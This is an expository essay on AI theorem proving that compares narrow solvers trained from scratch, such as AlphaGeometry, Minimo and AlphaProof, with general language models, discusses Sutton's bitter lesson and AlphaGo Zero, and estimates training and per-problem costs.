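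In the transfer formula, a new definition reduces the relevant target data to almost nothing, which is when pretraining helps most. The specialised provers' weak results in category theory and the 11-point drop of Han and colleagues' network on newer Mathlib theorems are consistent with the same being true of proofs. A general model may have been trained on an informal paper about the new object or a similar one, while a narrow solver has only the definition and what it can derive from it.

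Training on variants can give a solver thousands of problems about a single unfamiliar statement, and DeepMind's system generated some of its variants with ordinary programs instead of Gemini. A solver might be able to work out quite a lot about a new definition by practising this way before attempting a serious theorem about it. DeepMind has reported using this method only on competition problems, whose concepts were already in the library.

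## Where have solvers trained from scratch succeeded?

Some solvers have reached a high level in parts of mathematics without learning from human writing. In 2024, DeepMind's AlphaGeometry came close to the level of an olympiad gold medallist in plane geometry, using a language model trained only on machine-generated proofs. Earlier systems learned to prove theorems from large formal libraries without training on the human proofs in them. Some kinds of difficult proof therefore don't require general pretraining. But people helped all these solvers in other ways, such as by supplying problem statements, tactics or rules of deduction.

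### Human theorems without human proofs

In *Reinforcement Learning of Theorem Proving* (2018), Kaliszyk, Urban and colleagues took inspiration from programs that play Go. They started with leanCoP, a prover with a seven-line core that assumes a statement is false and tries to derive a contradiction. They replaced its usual search rules with a tree search that makes many quick trial runs and returns to the moves that have worked best. After each round, they trained one predictor to pick promising moves and another to estimate whether an unfinished proof would succeed. Both predictors were sets of decision trees, because neural networks had not done much better in early tests. People designed the features, such as the number of goals still open.

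The problems came from the library of Mizar, another proof assistant. The team held back a tenth of them for testing and allowed 200,000 steps per problem.

| Prover | Test problems solved (of 3,252) |
|---|---|
| Random moves | 431 |
| Tree search without learning | 804 |
| Standard version of leanCoP | 1,143 |
| Tree search after five rounds of learning | 1,624 |

The trained prover solved 42% more problems than the standard one but ran about four times slower, so its lead would be smaller if both had the same amount of time. Other automated provers had already solved every problem in the collection, so the test couldn't show whether learning made it possible to solve new ones. Progress also stopped early, with no gain from five more rounds. *Prolog Technology Reinforcement Learning Prover* (2020) describes a successor that did significantly better by training its move predictor only on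 successful attempts, because the failed ones had added a lot of noise.

In *Learning to Reason in Large Theories without Imitation* (2019), Bansal, Szegedy and colleagues worked on a harder version of the problem in HOL Light. The theorems covered topology, calculus, measure theory and other fields, and at each step the prover could choose from about 10,000 earlier theorems. An untrained network rarely picks useful ones, so it finds few proofs to learn from.

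The team got round this by adding some theorems that shared uncommon symbols with the goal, chosen with a standard scoring method from document search. Most of these theorems were irrelevant, but HOL Light's tactics can still work when given a few irrelevant theorems. One common tactic worked 87% of the time with eight random extra theorems, but only 6% of the time with 32. After each successful proof, a program removed the theorems one by one to see which ones the proof needed. The network then learned to favour those and avoid the rest.

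| What the network learned from | Proved (of 3,225) |
|---|---|
| Its own proofs, without suggestions | 7.0% |
| Human proofs only | 49.95% |
| Its own proofs, with suggestions | 56.3% |
| Its own proofs and human proofs, with suggestions | 59.9% |

The last two versions differed only in whether the network also saw human proofs, which added just 3.6 points once the network could find its own. The scoring method accounted for only part of the system's success. When the scoring method chose all the theorems and the network chose only the tactics, the system proved 43% of the test theorems at some point in training, compared with 64% for the full system.

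Learning without human proofs took a lot of computation, with one training run using more than 25 years of processor time spread over 2,000 processors. People had still written the 10,214 theorem statements that the prover practised on, and Bansal and colleagues deliberately left inventing new statements to later work. None of the networks had been trained on ordinary text, so the experiment doesn't show how much general pretraining would have added.

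In *TacticZero*, Wu, Walder and colleagues (2021) trained a prover for the proof assistant HOL4. It learned to choose tactics and to judge when to abandon a line of attack and return to an earlier one. It proved 132 of 268 test theorems in ten seconds each, while three established automated provers together proved 112. With the best fixed search strategy in place of its learned one, it proved 116.

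The test suited TacticZero, because the team had chosen only theorems they knew were provable with its nine tactics. The established provers still found 51 proofs that it missed. TacticZero also couldn't write new expressions. When a tactic needed an expression, it could only pick a variable already in the goal, so it couldn't have produced the 4 + 1 in the Metamath example.

All three systems are now history. AlphaProof later used a similar learning loop on a far larger scale, but DeepMind pretrained its network first.

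### Starting from the axioms

Minimo makes up its own problems. In *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), Poesia, Broman and colleagues gave it only the axioms of a subject and a small proof assistant called Peano. They trained separate versions for propositional logic (the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if"), arithmetic and group theory. The same network proposes conjectures and guides the search for their proofs.

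Minimo's network writes each conjecture by repeatedly choosing the next symbol from a program's list of legal options, so even its first conjectures, made with random weights, are well formed. Minimo then tries to prove them. It rates each proof by how unlikely the network was to choose those steps, and it learns to propose conjectures that are hard but that it can still prove.

At first, Minimo could prove only 10% to 20% of its conjectures. It still learned from failed searches, because they often proved something else. If Minimo tries to prove 2 + 1 = 0 and ends up proving 2 + 1 = 3, a program stores the proof as if 2 + 1 = 3 had been the goal. Without this step, the conjectures became trivial. In arithmetic, many just put unnecessary assumptions before 0 = 0.

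Over five rounds of 200 conjectures each, Minimo's longest proofs grew from 4 steps to 9 in group theory, from 5 to 11 in logic and from 4 to 7 in arithmetic. It also got better at proving theorems written by people. Only the final version could prove that (n + 1) + m = (n + m) + 1 for all natural numbers, which requires induction on the right variable.

But Minimo's harder conjectures were mostly just longer. In group theory, the conjecture with the longest proof was that if e = (g⁻¹)², then e² = e(e(e(g⁻¹)²)). Here e is the identity element, which leaves anything it multiplies unchanged, so both sides of the conclusion equal e and no mathematician would care about the theorem.

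Poesia and colleagues blame the fixed library. Minimo proves everything from the axioms and can't reuse its own theorems as lemmas, and proofs without lemmas can be exponentially longer. But a larger library would make Peano too slow, because Peano lists every legal move. Minimo's network was also tiny, with about 8.45 million weights, roughly 1/350 as many as AlphaProof's, and each training run took at most 16 hours on one graphics processor. More computing power would probably have helped, but not enough to overcome the exponential growth in proof length.

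Ota, Osa and Harada (2026), in *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System*, dealt with the missing lemmas in a very small setting. Their agent works in propositional logic with three axioms and one rule, *modus ponens*, which derives Y from X and X → Y (read "X implies Y"). Even A → A takes five steps:

```
Axiom 2:        (A → ((B → A) → A)) → ((A → (B → A)) → (A → A))
Axiom 1:        A → ((B → A) → A)
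Modus ponens:   (A → (B → A)) → (A → A)
Axiom 1:        A → (B → A)
Modus ponens:   A → A
```

The agent can take only seven steps per attempt, so without lemmas it couldn't get much further. After each generation of training, a program picks out general theorems that the agent has trouble proving again. These become lemmas, each of which the agent can use as a single step in the next generation. After six generations, the agent had discovered tens of thousands of theorems and built a library of 38 lemmas.

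These discoveries included proofs of 30% of a set of 30 problems from a logic textbook by Stephen Kleene. GPT-5, at its highest reasoning setting, proved about 23% in the same system. The comparison is unfair because GPT-5 had one attempt at each problem while the agent made more than a million attempts in training, and Ota and colleagues say that they are not claiming an advantage over language models in general. GPT-5 proved more of the problems when its prompt included lemmas that the agent had found without learning anything from people.

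However, propositional logic is unusually simple. A truth table can settle any statement in it, so the only difficulty is finding a proof from three awkward axioms. Ota and colleagues have yet to test their method on richer subjects. Their agent also adds theorems to its library but no new definitions.

### How AlphaGeometry made its own problems

AlphaGeometry did much better by working only on geometry, where random problems are useful. It combined a language model with a *deduction engine*, a program that applies the rules of geometry and simple algebra until it can derive nothing new (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024, *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*).

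The engine is fast, but it can reason only about points already in the diagram. Many geometry proofs need an *auxiliary construction*, such as an extra point or line that the problem doesn't mention. There are infinitely many possible constructions, and the language model is used to suggest a good one. If the engine still can't finish the proof, the model suggests another.

To teach the model this skill, Trinh and colleagues had to produce problems whose solutions contained auxiliary constructions. They did it in reverse:

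1. A program draws a random diagram, adding one object at a time.
2. The engine derives every fact it can about the diagram.
3. For each fact, the program traces back through the derivation to find which parts of the diagram it depends on.
4. If the proof uses a point that isn't needed to state the fact, the program removes that point from the problem and puts its construction into the solution.

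A simple example would be a triangle with two equal sides:

```
Random diagram:   triangle ABC with AB = AC; D is the midpoint of BC
Derived fact:     angle ABC = angle ACB
Used in proof:    A, B, C and D
Needed to state:  A, B and C only

Problem:          if AB = AC, show that angle ABC = angle ACB
Solution:         construct D, the midpoint of BC; then ...
```

D splits the triangle into two triangles whose corresponding sides are equal, so the two angles are equal. D was a random point in the original diagram, but adding D becomes the key idea of the solution once the program removes it from the problem.

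The team ran this on 100,000 processors for three days. After removing duplicates, they had about 100 million theorems with proofs, 9 million of which needed an auxiliary construction. They trained a network of 151 million weights from scratch on all the proofs, then trained it further on those 9 million. They tested it on 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad since 2000, none of which appeared in the training data.

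| System | Solved (of 30) |
|---|---|
| Wu's algebraic method | 10 |
| Deduction engine alone | 14 |
| Engine with constructions suggested by GPT-4 | 15 |
| Engine with constructions from human-written rules | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

The small network trained from scratch added 11 problems to the engine's score, while GPT-4 added one. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so this comparison is weak evidence about current general models. It does show that a narrow model could learn to invent new objects, a creative part of proving, from machine-generated data alone. AlphaGeometry also solved 21 problems when trained on a fifth of the data, and 21 when it skipped the first training stage and saw only proofs with constructions. Learning ordinary deduction apparently helped the network suggest better constructions, much as pretraining helps other provers, although all of AlphaGeometry's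 training text was machine-generated.

People still contributed a lot. They wrote the engine's rules and the menu of constructions for drawing diagrams, which includes concepts such as centroids and excentres. The random diagrams therefore combined ideas that geometers had found useful over many centuries. People also designed the formal language, which could express only 75% of the olympiad's non-combinatorial geometry problems. It couldn't express geometric inequalities, for example.

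### Geometry since 2024

Later work suggests that olympiad geometry may not need a language model. *Wu's Method Can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (2024) reported that Wu's method solved 15 of the 30 problems, and that combining it with symbolic deduction solved 21 on an ordinary laptop. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) reached 28 without a neural network, by using better hand-written rules to choose which points to add to each diagram. Even adding points at random reached silver-medal level. Much of AlphaGeometry's strength may therefore have come from its engine and how much it searched.

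DeepMind's AlphaGeometry 2 used a broader formal language, a faster engine and a larger model than the original AlphaGeometry. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) reports that it solved 42 of 50 olympiad problems, compared with 27 for the original. The paper also compares two networks of 3 billion weights, one trained from scratch and one pretrained on mathematics. The pretrained network predicted better at first, but after 200 billion tokens of geometry data the two were equally good. Pretraining saved some time but made no lasting difference, as the scarcity explanation predicts for a field with unlimited data.

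By 2025, general models could also solve some olympiad geometry problems in ordinary language. Specialised solvers remain competitive and need much less computation, as ByteDance's two-second solution at that year's olympiad suggests. However, they can only attempt problems that can be expressed in their formal language.

### Algorithms and stability

Narrow networks have also found mathematical objects that people had been looking for. *Discovering Faster Matrix Multiplication Algorithms with Reinforcement Learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepMind's AlphaTensor, which searches for faster ways to multiply matrices (grids of numbers) by playing a one-player game. Each move uses one multiplication of ordinary numbers, and the goal is to finish in the fewest moves. Since 1969, the best general method for multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices had needed 49 multiplications. AlphaTensor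 found a method with 47, but it works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0.

DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), which is based on general models, has since made progress on the same task. It uses Gemini models to write and revise programs, and it found a method with 48 multiplications that works for complex numbers. The two records apply to different kinds of arithmetic, so neither system clearly beat the other. But AlphaEvolve was not built for matrices, and DeepMind also used it on many other problems.

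Alfarano, Charton and Hayat (2024), in *Global Lyapunov Functions*, trained small networks from scratch to find *Lyapunov functions*. Such a function works like energy in a physical system with friction. If it falls along every path until the system comes to rest, the system is stable. Nobody knows a general method for finding one, but it is easy to start with a function and build a system that fits it:

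```
Choose the function:  V = x² + y²
Build a system:       x changes at the rate -x + y
                      y changes at the rate -x - y
Check:                V changes at the rate -2x² - 2y²
```

The last line is negative everywhere except at the resting point, so V proves that the system is stable. Reversing the order makes a training example, with the system as the problem and V as the answer. Networks trained on such examples did better than existing solvers on polynomial systems and found new functions for some systems that are not polynomial. As with AlphaGeometry, working backwards from the answer produced training problems that nobody knew how to solve directly.

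### What the successes have in common

The successes in geometry, matrix multiplication and stability have four things in common, all of which are also true of Go. Either a program could generate relevant problems with little computation, or the task was a single well-defined problem. The solver chose from a small set of moves or wrote short expressions in a simple language. A fast program could check the results. The set of concepts stayed fixed, so what the solver learned in training still applied in the test.

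Trinh and colleagues similarly write that their method would need a formal version of another field's objects and definitions, a way to generate random premises, a deduction engine and a way to trace the engine's deductions back to their premises. They expect difficulties even in combinatorics, where formal definitions are still at an early stage and building a strong engine would take deep expertise.

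General theorem proving easily meets the condition about checking, since Lean can check proofs in any field that people have formalised. The number of possible moves is a bigger obstacle, but probably not a decisive one. Bansal and colleagues' prover learned to choose from 10,000 theorems, and AlphaGeometry's network learned to invent new points, both without any general pretraining.

General theorem proving is short of relevant problems. The provers for Mizar, HOL Light and HOL4 all trained on statements that people had chosen, while the statements Minimo generated for itself were padded versions of trivial facts. General pretraining does not fully solve this problem. Chen and Li (2026) report in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* that when large language models invent problems for each other, the conjectures also tend to become artificially complicated without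 being fundamental.

Chen and Li model mathematics as a network in which theorems with similar meanings are linked. They show that if the network is well connected, a system that keeps moving at random between neighbouring theorems can make the number of proved theorems grow exponentially. But proving more theorems isn't necessarily progress, as Minimo's conjectures show. Chen and Li therefore propose a way to measure and increase the diversity of the conjectures. This could prevent a system from producing endless variations on one theme, although the theorems could still be uninteresting.

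Research mathematics also fails the condition of fixed concepts, because it keeps adding new definitions. A good definition makes a deep result short enough to state and use. Minimo can't write definitions, so it can only make a statement harder by making it longer. Ota and colleagues' lemmas shorten proofs but not statements. A from-scratch solver for all of mathematics would need to invent useful definitions as well as theorems, then learn to find the right ones in a growing library. Bansal and colleagues' system handled search through a large library, and Ota and colleagues' system handled the growth of a small one, but neither invented a definition.

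## Does the bitter lesson explain the outcome?

AI researchers often cite the *bitter lesson* as a reason to build ever larger language models. The phrase comes from an essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) looks back over 70 years of AI research and concludes that general methods that take advantage of growing computing power are the most effective in the end, by a large margin.

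### Sutton's argument

Sutton wrote the essay as a history, but his reasoning comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Computing gets exponentially cheaper, so researchers have far more of it within slightly more time than a typical project takes.
2. Search and learning keep improving as they get more computing.
3. Knowledge that researchers build in by hand helps at first, but the gains level off. It also tends to complicate a system in ways that make extra computing harder to use.
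4. Time spent building in knowledge is time not spent on search and learning.
5. Therefore, systems based on search and learning eventually overtake systems based on hand-built knowledge.

Sutton supports the bitter lesson with a series of cases. The program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to program in a human understanding of the game. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Computer Go and computer vision later followed the same pattern. Sutton does not mention theorem provers.

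### Two opposite predictions

Sutton argued against relying on knowledge that researchers build in by hand. It is less clear how his argument applies to knowledge that a network learns from human writing, so it leads to two opposite predictions about theorem proving.

One reading of the bitter lesson, which might be called the scale reading, is that pretraining is simply learning on a huge scale, so the largest model trained on the most text should win. Sutton's essay gives this reading some support, since he counts deep learning's success in speech recognition as an example of the lesson even though those systems learned from huge sets of human speech. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy reports in *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025) that people who build leading language models generally assume the lesson favours their models, because these improve so reliably with more computing.

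If the bitter lesson is read as favoring learning from experience, then training on text is a way of building in human knowledge. On this reading, the winner should be a system that learns from its own attempts and checks the results. Sutton's closing remarks fit this reading better, since he wants agents that "can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered."

The bitter lesson favours a general model with tools if it is read as a claim about scale, but it favours a network that starts from random weights and practises in Lean if it is read as a claim about experience.

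### The evidence from Go

AlphaGo Zero is the best evidence for the experience reading. Given a position, its network suggested moves and estimated who would win. Before each move in training, a search program used these suggestions to explore 1,600 continuations and usually found a better move than the network's first choice. Silver and colleagues then trained the network to match the search's choices and predict the winner of the game. The improved network made the next search stronger, which gave the network better moves to learn from.

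After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, which had taken months to train. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat that version 100–0. A larger network then trained for 40 days and 29 million games. The table gives its Elo rating, a measure of playing strength on which a 200-point lead means a 75% chance of winning.

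| Player | Learned from | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | Human games, then self-play | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | Human games, then self-play | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (2017) | Human games, then self-play | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | Self-play only | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Zero without search | Self-play only | 3,055 |

The 327-point Elo gap between AlphaGo Zero and Master implies that AlphaGo Zero should win about 87% of their games, and it won 89 out of 100. Search mattered even more, since AlphaGo Zero's network was rated over 2,100 points lower without it.

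Master is the most useful comparison for theorem proving because, like a modern prover, it was trained first to imitate people and then by reinforcement learning. It lost to a player trained without the imitation step. However, Master also relied on hand-designed descriptions of the board and a hand-designed way to judge positions by quickly playing out games. The match can't show how much of the gap came from the human games and how much from these hand-designed parts.

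Human games also didn't limit Master to a human level, since it beat top professionals 60–0 online. In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel concludes from the AlphaGo programs that human data isn't necessarily harmful but stops helping much at a large enough scale.

AlphaGo Zero succeeded because of better design as well as more computing. When David Silver, who led the research, and his colleagues trained different network designs on the same games, two design changes each improved play by about 600 Elo points. In its match against AlphaGo Lee, AlphaGo Zero also ran on only four of Google's AI chips, while AlphaGo Lee used 48. Smithsonian Magazine's *Latest AI Teaches Itself to Play Go With No Human Help* quotes Silver as saying that algorithms had mattered much more than big data or massive computation. This is compatible with Sutton's view, since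 he said in a later interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, that AI does need sophisticated algorithms, as long as they scale with computing.

AlphaGo Zero started with some human knowledge. DeepMind gave it the rules, a scoring method, the grid shape of the board and the fact that rotating or reflecting a position doesn't change its value. A prover could start with similarly little (axioms, rules of inference and a proof checker), though it would also need worthwhile problems to practise on.

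### The case for learning from experience

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) divides recent AI into three periods. In the era of simulation, agents such as AlphaZero mastered games and other simulated tasks by trial and error. In the era of human data, language models learned a wide range of tasks from text. Silver and Sutton expect a third era, in which agents learn mostly from their own interactions with the world.

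They think imitation alone can make a system competent at many things but probably not superhuman at the most important ones. High-quality human data is running out, and by definition it contains no new theorems. Imitation also passes on mistakes. A system trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have attributed physical events to spirits, and only contact with the real world could have corrected it.

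This last argument is weaker for formal mathematics. Lean rejects an invalid step whatever its source, so a prover that has learned human errors can't get them into a finished proof. Human habits could still limit which approaches the prover tries, and Lean can't correct that.

Silver and Sutton's main mathematical example is AlphaProof, which they describe as starting from about 100,000 human proofs and generating 100 million more. They don't mention that it was pretrained on human text or that the statements it practiced proving came from human-written problems, so the example doesn't show that a prover could learn without human data.

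In the September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, Patel asked Sutton about language models. Sutton called it "an interesting question" whether they are a case of the bitter lesson. He said they use massive computing but are also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge. He expected systems that learn from experience to overtake them eventually, which would be another instance of the lesson.

Patel suggested starting with a language model and adding experience later. Sutton agreed that nothing rules this out in principle, but said it has always turned out badly in practice. He speculated that researchers become locked into the approach based on human knowledge. His deeper objection was that language models have no goal beyond predicting text, and so no standard for what they ought to say. When Patel pointed to their success at olympiad mathematics, Sutton replied that "the math problems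 are different", because a system working on them can have the goal of finding a proof. By his own account, then, this objection barely applies to theorem proving.

In the Sequoia interview, Sutton described language models as both a positive and a negative example of the lesson. He said that learning from the internet let them scale enormously, but that the internet is finite and will eventually limit them. He also called synthetic data "a big mistake", because the real world is far more complicated than any program that imitates it. That worry is reasonable for robots, but it doesn't apply to geometry, because a problem generated by a machine is still a real geometry problem. Khurram Javed, who founded the company Oak Lab with Sutton, raised a difficulty that does apply to mathematics, which is that people still have to decide which synthetic data is worth generating.

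### The case for starting with text

Karpathy accepts much of Sutton's criticism. People write the text that language models learn from, curate the examples for fine-tuning, and choose the tasks for reinforcement learning. But he calls the models "practically" in line with the bitter lesson, at least compared with most earlier AI.

Karpathy's reason is the *cold start problem*, in which a network with random weights rarely succeeds and so has little to learn from. He contrasts such a network with a newborn zebra, which can run within minutes only because evolution has already prepared its brain. Researchers can't rerun evolution, so they prepare the network by pretraining it on internet data. He doubts that AlphaZero shows a way around the cold start problem, because Go is a simple, closed environment compared with the real world.

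Patel makes a similar case with an analogy he credits to Ilya Sutskever, who co-wrote the GPT-f paper. Pretraining data is like fossil fuel, which will run out but was a necessary step between water wheels and solar panels. Patel thinks a method that needs no human data will probably surpass today's approach one day, but he claims that nobody could have trained a model to win olympiad gold by reinforcement learning from scratch.

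He gives no experiment to support this, and there is some reason to doubt it. Bansal and colleagues' earlier HOL Light prover overcame its cold start without pretraining, once a simple scoring method suggested relevant theorems. This shows that a prover can get started without pretraining, though a similar method might not be enough for olympiad problems, which are a different test from library theorems.

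The success of general models doesn't show which of the two readings is right, because these models learn from both text and practice. According to Karpathy, leading AI companies now routinely follow pretraining with reinforcement learning. The models' success could therefore be due to the text, on the scale reading, or to the practice, on the experience reading.

The experience reading is also hard to refute, because Sutton gives no deadline. By his account, search and learning took 20 years longer to win in Go than in chess. Someone who favours solvers trained from scratch can always say that these solvers will win later. Sutton told Patel that the lesson is an observation about 70 years of history and need not hold for the next 70.

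### Hand-built and narrow are different things

Both readings are about where a system's knowledge comes from, not how many subjects it covers. People often confuse the two because early narrow systems were usually also hand-built.

Sutton calls a method "general" if it works on many problems, even if each system built with it does only one thing. Most of the winning systems in his essay did one task, such as playing chess or recognising speech. Patel pointed out to Sutton that MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, needed separate training for each game. Sutton answered that the idea behind it was "totally general" and that its makers had not set out to build one agent for every game.

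The same distinction applies to provers:

| System | Source of its knowledge | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Wu's method | Rules written by people | Geometry |
| AlphaGo Zero | Its own games | Go |
| Bansal and colleagues' prover | Its own proofs of theorems chosen by people | HOL Light's library |
| GPT-f | Web text, human proofs and its own proofs | Metamath |
| General model with tools | Text of all kinds, then reinforcement learning | Many subjects |

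Sutton's argument counts against Wu's method, because people wrote its rules, but not against AlphaGo Zero or the HOL Light prover. Both are just as specialised, but they can use more computing to search further and learn more.

The bitter lesson helps explain why hand-engineered provers lost ground. A learned prover can improve with more practice, without anyone having to rewrite its rules by hand. Kaliszyk and colleagues' version of leanCoP, for example, solved more problems after learning replaced its usual search rules. But a geometry solver with better hand-written rules later beat AlphaGeometry.

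The bitter lesson does not explain why the winning provers were general as well as scalable. Silver and Sutton suggest an explanation for AI as a whole. Self-taught agents did well on closed problems with a precise measure of success, but could not extend that success to open-ended ones. Human text covered a huge variety of tasks, so researchers largely abandoned self-taught agents in favour of general models.

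That reason doesn't apply directly to theorem provers, since a proof checker measures success precisely. But the same shift could have affected them indirectly. If researchers and computing moved to language models because of what those models could do outside mathematics, few people would have been left to test how far a large prover trained from scratch could go.

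## Did general models win because their cost was already shared?

Programmers, office workers and companies pay for general language models, so these models would exist even if nobody used them for mathematics. A mathematician who wants a prover pays only to connect such a model to a proof assistant and run it. Someone who builds a narrow solver has to recover its whole cost from mathematics. General models could therefore have won even if narrow solvers were just as good at proving theorems.

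### A simple cost model

Suppose a mathematician has q problems and could solve them with either kind of system.

```
General route costs:       S + q · v_g
Narrow route costs:        F + q · v_n
General route is cheaper:  S + q · v_g < F + q · v_n
```

S is the cost of adapting a general model to formal proof, for instance by writing the program that connects it to Lean. F is the full fixed cost of the narrow solver, including its training. v_g and v_n are the costs of running the general model and the narrow solver on one problem.

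S is normally much smaller than F. If the general model also costs no more per problem, it is cheaper for any number of problems. If the narrow solver costs less per problem, it becomes the better choice only once the number of problems passes a break-even point:

```
q = (F − S) / (v_g − v_n)
```

The cost of training the general model does not appear separately, because its makers would have spent that money anyway. Customers repay some of it through the price of each use, which is part of v_g, but only a small share of them are mathematicians. If mathematicians had to pay for a leading general model by themselves, a narrow solver might well be cheaper.

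### What AlphaProof would cost

AlphaProof gives the best available figure for F, although it was not a from-scratch solver. Hubert and colleagues report that its main training took about 80,000 TPU-days, or 1.92 million TPU-hours, on Google's v6e chip, also called Trillium. According to the consultancy Redress Compliance, Google rents out this chip in the United States for $2.70 an hour on demand, or $1.22 an hour with a three-year commitment.

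| Stage | TPU-hours | At $2.70 | At $1.22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main training | 1,920,000 | $5.18 million | $2.34 million |
| Training on variants of one problem, 500 TPU-days | 12,000 | $32,400 | $14,640 |
| Training on variants of one problem, 50 TPU-days | 1,200 | $3,240 | $1,464 |
| Search on one problem, 12 TPU-hours | 12 | $32 | $15 |
| Search on one problem, 2 TPU-minutes | 0.03 | $0.09 | $0.04 |

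Prices vary by place. heise online's *KI-Chips* lists $2.97 an hour for Amsterdam, at which the main training would cost $5.7 million. Google owns DeepMind and designs the chips, so DeepMind's real cost was presumably lower than any of these estimates. But the estimates cover only the main training and leave out pretraining, the translation of practice problems into Lean, failed experiments and salaries.

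Pretraining was probably a small part of AlphaProof's training cost. Training a network takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, and AlphaProof's 3 billion weights were pretrained on about 15 trillion tokens, counting repeats. At 40% of the top speed that heise online gives for the chip, this would take about 200,000 TPU-hours and cost around $550,000. Starting from random weights would therefore have saved DeepMind only about a tenth of the cost of the main training, and that saving would have disappeared if the main training had then taken much more than a tenth longer.

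A narrow solver can still need a lot of computing after it is trained. At the heaviest setting, running it on 160 problems took as much computing as all of the main training. DeepMind's olympiad and Putnam tests together had 447 problems, so running them at this setting took nearly three times as much computing as the main training.

Hubert and colleagues acknowledge that training on this scale is probably beyond most academic groups. A cost of several million dollars could easily explain why university researchers turned to existing general models. It is a weaker explanation for Google and OpenAI, which could afford to train a system like AlphaProof.

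### Open Erdős problems in 2026

DeepMind later used AlphaProof, a specialised prover, as a tool for a general model. In May 2026, Chaudhuri and colleagues compared four agents built on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The basic agent writes a proof, reads Lean's error messages and revises. A second agent can also send unproved steps to AlphaProof. A third keeps a shared pool of partial proofs, which a cheaper model ranks so that later attempts can build on the most promising ones. The fourth agent, which was the strongest, uses both AlphaProof and the shared pool.

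Problem 125 on the online list of Erdős problems shows how Gemini and AlphaProof worked together. It concerns sums of two numbers, one written in base 3 and the other in base 4, using only the digits 0 and 1. The question, open since 1996, was whether such sums always make up at least some fixed positive share of the whole numbers up to N once N is large. The agent proved that they do not. In an example run, Gemini proposed this answer and wrote a plan with four unproved steps, three of which AlphaProof proved. Gemini flagged the fourth as too big and split it into smaller lemmas. AlphaProof then took less than three minutes to prove everything that remained.

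The strongest agent solved 9 of the 353 Erdős problems it tried, at a few hundred dollars each. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of integer sequences. The team then ran the other agents on the nine solved Erdős problems, and the basic agent solved all nine with 100 attempts at each. The main paper compares costs in detail for six of the nine. The strongest agent was two to five times cheaper than the basic one on two of these, including problem 125, but about half as cost-efficient on the other four. Adding AlphaProof alone to the basic agent made it more efficient on two problems and made little difference on the rest.

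The comparison favoured the strongest agent because it used only problems that agent had already solved. The basic agent might have solved some of the other 344.

The figure of a few hundred dollars also covers only the successes. If all 353 searches had cost $300 each, the total would have been about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 per solved problem. The true figure was probably higher, because the agent stopped an unsuccessful search only after 3,000 rounds of work. AlphaProof added about $60 per problem for 27.5 TPU-hours, or $2.18 an hour, which is in line with Google's rental prices.

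A simpler program has since done better on most of the same problems. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro an efficient connection to Lean and let it keep working, without AlphaProof or a shared pool of proofs. On five of the six problems, its attempts succeeded 82.5% of the time at an average of $121 per success. DeepMind's strongest agent had succeeded 76% of the time at $317. But on problem 125, all sixteen of h1's attempts ended when Lean ran out of time. DeepMind's agent may have succeeded there because of AlphaProof, although it also had the shared pool.

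Other researchers have combined general and specialised systems. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes how GPT-5.2 Pro found proofs of several Erdős problems in January 2026 and Aristotle wrote them in Lean. Some of these problems were easier than their fame suggests, and one had appeared in China's 2012 olympiad team selection test. The cost of solving an Erdős problem therefore depends greatly on the problem.

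### How many problems would repay a narrow solver?

Suppose a narrow solver costs $5.184 million to train, like AlphaProof, and could solve research problems for $60 each. Suppose a general model costs $100,000 to adapt and $300 per problem. On these rough numbers, the narrow solver would become cheaper overall after about 21,000 problems.

```
(5,184,000 − 100,000) / (300 − 60) = about 21,200 problems
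```

The online catalogue of Erdős problems contains just over 1,200. If the solver became outdated after two years, it would need 29 new problems a day to repay the cost of its training. At h1's price of $121, the break-even point would rise to about 83,000 problems. The $100,000 figure is invented, and no narrow solver has this ability. The example shows only that a general model could cost less overall than an equally able solver that costs a fifth as much per problem.

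A narrow solver would have a better chance with millions of easy problems, such as the small proofs programmers need to verify software. If it saved a dollar on each, it would recover its training cost after about 5 million problems.

General models are now so cheap to use on competition problems that a narrow solver like AlphaProof may not save money. Requena and colleagues built a minimal agent that cost an average of $12.60 per problem across five tests, including failures. The table compares this agent with AlphaProof at the on-demand price and with h1 running DeepSeek V4 Flash, an inexpensive model.

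| System | Putnam problems solved | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof, 2 TPU-minutes | 27.9% | $0.09 |
| AlphaProof, 12 TPU-hours | 39.4% | $32 |
| AlphaProof, 500 TPU-days | 56.1% | $32,400 |
| Minimal agent with Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.7% | $12.60 (average of five tests) |
| h1 with DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89.0% | $1.08 |

The minimal agent came close to AlphaProof's best score at about 1/2,600 of the cost, and AlphaProof's figures don't include its training. However, the comparison is far from even, because AlphaProof is an older system and a narrow solver built in 2026 could probably be much more efficient. DeepMind also tested AlphaProof only on a part of the collection held out of training, while the general models may have seen informal solutions. At its cheapest setting, AlphaProof still solved more than a quarter of its problems for nine cents each.

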